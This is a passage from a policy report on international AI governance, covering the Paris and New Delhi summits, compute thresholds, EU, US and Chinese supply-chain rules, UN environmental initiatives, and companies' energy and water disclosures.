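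The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The environment was apparently not part of the British objection. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the government said it had signed the summit's agreement on sustainability, and the French ministry lists the UK among the coalition's supporters.

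Safety advocates were angry. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), published four days before the summit, had asked for an expert session on loss of control and for red lines on dangers such as AI systems that replicate themselves. After seeing the declaration, the institute urged countries not to sign it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who contributed to both the compute paper and the two-track proposal, made the same complaint in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

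Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, defended the broader programme. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," she told AFP, as The News reported. She had also said there was no evidence of the risk that AI could escape human control. Some campaigners also saw a gain. Müller and Spielkamp wrote in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, for AlgorithmWatch, that the debate about making AI itself sustainable had entered international politics and was "there to stay".

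The Paris summit therefore only partly supports the dilution argument. The larger crowd did make consensus harder, as CSIS observed, but there is little sign that water or minerals displaced safety. The French government wanted to promote investment, announcing €109 billion, and its envoy doubted the risk that safety advocates most wanted to discuss. A host with those views could have sidelined safety at a small summit too.

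### The India summit

India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with seven working groups. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum on AI safety diplomacy, told Transformer (*India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, 2026) that he feared "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, replied that safety was still on the agenda but that conversations had moved on and "the worst has not come true".

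The India AI Impact Summit had a working group on safety, but the group had little effect on the main results. The New Delhi Declaration did not mention frontier AI, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by IAPS, a think tank that works on advanced AI. Companies promised to share anonymised insights into how people use their products and to test them in more languages. At the Seoul summit in 2024, they had promised not to develop or deploy a frontier model if they could not keep its risks below a set limit.

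The New Delhi summit did not prioritize the environment either. None of its seven working groups mentioned the environment in its title, although one dealt with "Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency". The Indian government mostly treated the supply chain as something to build, and it announced infrastructure pledges of more than $250 billion. Both the Paris and New Delhi summits gave more weight to access and investment than to safety or environmental protection.

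In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) responded to the two summits by renewing the call for separate tracks. A narrower agenda seems to produce more specific promises, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone keeps them. IAPS noted that several companies had still not published the safety frameworks they pledged at Seoul.

### Objections to governing through compute

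Better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and would need 2,900 of the illustrative chips instead of 29,000. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training, which a training threshold does not count. Some worrying systems may fall far below the threshold anyway. The Future of Life Institute's fact sheet notes that small specialised models beat large general ones at modelling proteins, which has obvious uses in medicine and possible uses in weapons.

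Defenders of thresholds reply that the largest developers benefit from better algorithms too, so new dangerous abilities should usually appear first in the largest training runs. That would give governments a warning, though it would not stop smaller groups from catching up later. Sastry and colleagues recommended revising the controls periodically, but also exempting small-scale computing. If efficiency keeps improving, regulators will eventually have to choose between a threshold that misses dangerous models and one that covers universities and ordinary businesses.

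Distributed training creates a different gap. A developer could split the example run across ten sites with 2,900 chips and about 4 megawatts each, none of which would attract much attention. Slow connections between sites used to make this very inefficient, but researchers have since found ways to train with much less communication. A rule can partly close this gap by counting all the operations that go into one model, wherever they take place. But the count relies on honest reporting, and enforcing the rule against a developer who misreports requires the registry, the location checks, and cooperation from every country with a site.

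The most important objection for the Global South is that chip controls could entrench the advantage of countries that already have the chips. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that many other countries already depend on technology they do not fully control. Sastry and colleagues themselves listed the centralisation of power among the risks of governing compute. The two-track proposal could centralise power further, because one suggested criterion for joining the advanced-AI track is a country's own AI capability, which would leave most countries with no say over the risks they share.

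Lucia Velasco argued in Transformer that an AI superpower has no incentive to discuss national security with countries far from the frontier. There is some evidence that a small group could agree. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva security-policy centre GCSP, argues that the major powers are starting to agree about catastrophic risks. But the American delegation in New Delhi explicitly rejected global governance of AI, so excluding the other countries would not by itself produce a treaty.

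Other replies concern how the rules are designed. A 10²⁶ threshold places no burden on a country whose developers train only small models. Sastry and colleagues discussed using control over compute to spread access between countries as well as to restrict it. Whether a registry entrenches anyone depends on who runs it and what they do with the information. Countries that buy chips would have good reason to distrust a registry run by the countries that sell them, particularly while the United States uses export controls to decide who may have the best chips.

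## What governments, UN agencies and companies already do

Governments already regulate much of the AI supply chain, mostly through trade, security and energy law. Many of the binding rules control who can obtain chips and minerals. The main exception is the European Union (EU), which requires data centres to report their energy and water use. The international measures written specifically for AI's environmental effects are all voluntary.

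| Measure | Links covered | Main purpose | Binding? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-centre reporting | Power and water at each site | Efficiency | Yes | Mining, chip-making, AI's share of the load |
| EU AI Act, energy documents | General-purpose models | Oversight | Yes | Water, minerals, publication |
| US chip licences | Chips and access to them through the cloud | Security | Yes | Environmental effects |
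| Pax Silica (US-led partnership) | Minerals to data centres | Secure supply | No | Limits on water use or emissions |
| China's rare-earth licences | Refined metals and magnets | Security and bargaining power | Yes | Harm around mines |
| China's 2025 action plan | Power, data centres, models | Development | No | China's own export controls |
| UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation | Most of the chain | Ethics | No | Enforcement |
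| UN transparency initiative | Companies' carbon, water and land footprints | Disclosure | No | Minerals |
| Antalya AI Pledge | Power, data centres, electronic waste | Climate | No | Mining |

### The European Union

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with a power demand above 500 kilowatts to report publicly, according to the European Commission. Each year, operators report their energy and water use, the share of renewable power and how much waste heat they reuse. The threshold is low, since the illustrative training run in the previous section needed about 40,000 kilowatts.

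The public sees much less than regulators. The European Commission collects the reports in a European database and publishes aggregated figures on an online dashboard. The directive also requires operators to publish information themselves, but it protects trade secrets. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* mentions "multiple challenges" over confidentiality and commercially sensitive data.

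On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed a public label for each site. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to scrutinise the rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, describes grades from A to G on two measures:

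- Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site gets an A at 1.15 or less and a G above 1.90.
- Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a site takes in for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses. A site gets an A at 0.10 or less and a G above 1.00.

A site whose computers use a steady 10 megawatts, or 87.6 million kilowatt-hours a year, could take in up to 8.8 million litres of water a year and still get an A for water on the label. Above 87.6 million litres, it would get a G. The label also shows where the site's energy comes from and whether the site can adjust its demand to help the grid.

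Grading power and water separately is sensible, because a company that switches to air cooling will usually improve its water grade and worsen its power grade. But WUE leaves out the water used to generate electricity, which the UN University puts at a world average of 9.9 litres per kilowatt-hour, about ten times the threshold for a G. The two ratios also don't separate AI from other computing. Joining the scheme is optional for data centres still at the design stage, so people living near a planned site could lack information, as people in Uruguay did.

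Data centre operators would have to display the first labels by August 2027, but they would not have to reach a particular grade. The European Commission plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The supporting study started in early 2026 and runs for 24 months, so it is due to finish after the proposal.

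Jones Day's *Green data centers pioneering energy efficiency and sustainability in the EU* (2026) describes an EU plan to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years through simpler permits and possibly state aid, on condition that the sites use energy and water efficiently. The International Energy Agency expects EU data centres to use 114 terawatt-hours in 2030, up about 68 per cent from 68 terawatt-hours in 2024. If every site cut its power usage effectiveness (total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses) from, say, 1.4 to 1.15, that would save only 18 per cent of the energy needed for the same computing.

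Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document each model's energy consumption, which they may estimate from the compute used if they did not measure it. They must show the document to regulators on request but need not publish it, and most free, open-source models are exempt. The Act does not require developers to document water or mineral use. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act would not remove the energy requirement. The EU therefore has separate records for sites and models, and no rule that connects them.

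The EU's rules on minerals are patchier. Since 2021, importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold have had to check their supply chains to avoid financing armed groups. The rule omits copper, cobalt, gallium and rare earths. A broader law requires large companies to look for human rights and environmental harm among their suppliers, whatever the material. But in early 2026 the EU limited it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and delayed it until July 2029. It also covers foreign companies that sell enough in the EU, so it should still reach the largest cloud providers.

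### The United States

The US government treats minerals, chips and power as strategic infrastructure. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. That month President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, partly by looking for exemptions from environmental review. He also revoked a Biden order that tied AI data centres on federal land to new clean power.

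Pax Silica extends this approach to allies. The State Department launched the partnership in December 2025 to make supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure less dependent on rivals, chiefly China. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. The declaration is a non-binding political commitment to cooperate and invest. It covers nearly as much of the supply chain as the Global South coalitions want the UN to cover, but its members want to secure mineral supplies, while the coalitions want to protect people who live near the mines.

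The export rules are binding and apply far beyond US borders. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. The rule affects which customers a data centre in Malaysia, for example, can serve, because its owner needs American chips. A government could also attach conditions on water or emissions to such a licence. The United States has shown no interest in doing so, and buyers would have good reason to resent it.

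### China

China is more willing to discuss the environment in AI diplomacy. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 proposes common standards for AI's energy and water efficiency, along with low-power chips and more efficient algorithms. In the plan, China also asks countries to build clean power, networks and data centres, and to help the Global South do the same. At home, in 2024, the government set a target of bringing data centres' average PUE below 1.5 by the end of 2025.

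Capacity-building is central to China's offer. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure, and China later set up a group of friendly states at the UN to promote the idea. At the launch of the action plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China wanted to host in Shanghai. These proposals meet some of the Southern coalitions' demands for computing and training, but they would also create customers for Chinese technology.

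China has objected to chip controls since at least October 2023, when its Global AI Governance Initiative opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt the AI supply chain. It has also used its own position in that chain in a similar way, requiring export licences for gallium since 2023 and for seven rare earths since April 2025.

In October 2025 China announced much broader rules. They would have required licences even for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the rules for a year. Most of them had not yet taken effect, so it remains unclear whether companies could have traced such small amounts. Still, China was prepared to demand this tracing for security, while companies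 often say that tracing minerals for human rights purposes is impractical.

The United States and China also signed the declaration of the 2026 New Delhi summit. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) reports that 86 countries backed the declaration, which calls for secure and energy-efficient AI but contains no concrete commitments. Neither country has accepted an international limit on the environmental effects of its own AI industry.

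### UN agencies

The broadest existing text is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted in November 2021. They agreed that governments and companies should assess AI's environmental impact over its whole life cycle, including carbon emissions, energy use and the extraction of raw materials, and that nobody should use AI where the environmental damage would be disproportionate. More than 190 countries have adopted the Recommendation, but it is not binding, as UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, points out.

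Much of the economic evidence comes from the *Digital Economy Report 2024* by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. The report follows digital equipment from mining through use to disposal and estimates that making a two-kilogram computer takes about 800 kilograms of raw materials. It also finds that developing countries formally collect less than a tenth of their electronic waste. The report supports the argument that producing countries should process more of their own minerals, but most of its figures cover digital technology in general, so they can't be used to work out how much of the damage is due to AI.

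In February 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, published guidelines (L.1801) for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems. ITU (2026) calls them the first international guidelines for measuring AI's full footprint. In Geneva, the civil society coalitions asked for a common method like this, but ITU standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law.

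UNEP also campaigns for better measurement, and it joined ITU and France in launching the sustainable AI coalition in Paris. In December 2025, UNEP's governing body, the UN Environment Assembly, adopted resolution 7/9 on the environmental sustainability of AI systems. Like the minerals resolution from the same session, it does not bind states.

The strongest UN rule on any part of the chain covers electronic waste in general and does not mention AI. Since January 2025, the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, has required exporters to get the receiving country's consent for all shipments of electronic waste, including worn-out AI servers. The United States, which has the most data centres of any country, has never ratified the convention and is not bound by it.

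### The Secretary-General's transparency initiative

On 23 June 2026, António Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative in London. He asked "every major AI company" to measure and disclose the carbon, water and land footprints of its systems, as Bloomberg Law's *UN Unveils Proposal to Monitor AI's Environmental Impact* (2026) reports. He set a 2030 target for renewable power but no date for disclosure.

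United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026) says that the published figures should be comparable across companies. It names no company that has joined. This is not very surprising, because a UN official cited in Schonhardt's *UN chief urges AI industry to quit fossil fuels* (2026) said the UN announced the initiative without asking the industry for input. Guterres repeated the request in July, but his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to pursue it.

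The three footprints are the same as those in the UN University's study, and none covers minerals. A company could therefore answer every question fully without saying where its copper came from or who mined it.

### The Antalya pledge

In November, at the UN climate summit COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, the Turkish presidency and ITU launched the voluntary *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*. It covers clean power, efficient data centres, environmental reporting and help for developing countries. The signatories recognise AI's growing demand for water, land and "critical materials", but the actions they promise on hardware mostly concern efficiency, reuse and recycling, and none address conditions at mines.

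The signatories also affirm that the pledge creates "no new obligations". Governments can choose further commitments from an annex, including to "progressively request" environmental data from AI providers and to "progressively require" zero- or low-emission power. The power standard is looser than the renewable power Guterres wanted because it allows nuclear energy. The signatories plan to review progress at each annual climate summit until 2030. The pledge lists AI summits among the forums that could support these reviews, but not the UN's Global Dialogue.

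The COP31 AI pledge had 90 endorsements at its launch. Only nine were from countries, and South Korea was the only large one, according to bdnews24.com's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). Alibaba was the only big technology company to endorse it. ITU will keep the pledge open until the next summit in late 2027, so the list may grow.

Evan Tachovsky of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, argued in its *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) that the pledge pointed in the right direction but lacked accountability. He objected that it had no commitment to involve communities in decisions about data centres and no safeguards for water and air quality. He wanted mandatory disclosure and a requirement that companies pay for their own grid upgrades. The pledge mentions "appropriately allocating"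 such costs but lets each signatory decide what is appropriate.

### What companies disclose

Without a binding global standard, companies choose what to count. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, compared the four largest American data-centre companies for Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). He ranked Meta first for transparency, Google and Microsoft about equal, and Amazon last, partly because it does not publish its electricity consumption. Microsoft had just begun to publish water and power figures for individual sites.

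Only Meta reports the water used to generate its electricity. De Vries-Gao calculated that this was about 24 times what its data centres used directly, so a company that reports only direct use might be leaving out 96 per cent of the total. He cautioned that Meta may not be typical. Peter Gleick, a water researcher who co-founded the Pacific Institute in California, told Axios that it was "probably not totally fair" to hold technology companies accountable for a power station's water, though he thought the question legitimate. Companies can influence this water use by choosing where to build and whose power to buy, so there is a good case for reporting it separately from direct use.

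Differences in what companies count matter even more for individual models. In 2025 Google and the French AI company Mistral each published an estimate for a typical use of its chatbot.

| | Google, August 2025 | Mistral, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What it measured | The median text prompt in the Gemini app | An answer of 400 tokens, about a page, from Mistral's assistant |
| Electricity | 0.24 watt-hours | Not published |
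| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 0.03 grams | 1.14 grams |
| Water | 0.26 millilitres | 45 millilitres |
| Boundary | Chips, supporting and idle machines, and cooling; carbon also includes making the hardware | A life-cycle study that also counts effects further up the supply chain |
| Left out | Training, water for generating electricity, networks and users' devices | Users' devices; training counted in a separate total |

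Mistral's water figure is about 170 times Google's, but this does not mean that its model uses 170 times as much water. Counting the water used to generate Google's 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, at the world average of 9.9 litres per kilowatt-hour, would add 2.4 millilitres to Google's figure, raising it tenfold to about 2.6 millilitres. The remaining gap could come from longer answers, less efficient hardware, the local power supply or other choices of method, but the published figures are not detailed enough to determine which.

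The carbon figures have a similar problem. Google's total includes credit for the clean power it buys under contract. At the world average emissions rate for electricity, the power for its prompt alone would cause about 0.10 grams of emissions, more than three times the published total.

Mistral also put the total for training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months at 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281 million litres of water. Unlike Google, it estimated the minerals and other materials used up. Google gave no total for Gemini. Outsiders can't calculate one from the figure for a median prompt, because they don't know how many prompts there are and the median is a poor guide to the heaviest uses, such as long reasoning or video.

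### Pledges on power and water

Companies made several promises in 2026 as opposition to data centres grew in the United States. In January, Microsoft said it would pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and would use 40 per cent less water per unit of computing by 2030. Anthropic promised in February to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and to offset price rises they cause for other customers. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a White House pledge to pay for the new power supply and grid connections their data centres require.

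Efficiency targets do not limit total water use or emissions. If Microsoft doubled its computing while meeting its water target, it would use 20 per cent more water. Amazon told reporters during COP31 that it would cut the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65 per cent between 2019 and 2030, but its emissions from electricity would still rise if it used more than about 2.9 times as much electricity as in 2019. Amazon does not publish its electricity consumption, so outsiders cannot check whether the total is rising or falling.

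Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, told Axios that all companies building data centres should disclose their footprints, preferably under one standard. Boris Gamazaychikov, who advises companies on AI's environmental effects, did not expect regulation soon and thought pressure from business customers would do more. These customers may well get figures for their own carbon accounts, but they have less reason to ask how a data centre affects a nearby river.

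Regulators can turn a promise about power costs into an obligation. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved terms that require large new data centres served by the power company AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they say they will need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This protects other customers from paying for power lines that a data centre asked for and never used. The commission used its ordinary powers over electricity prices and did not need an AI law.
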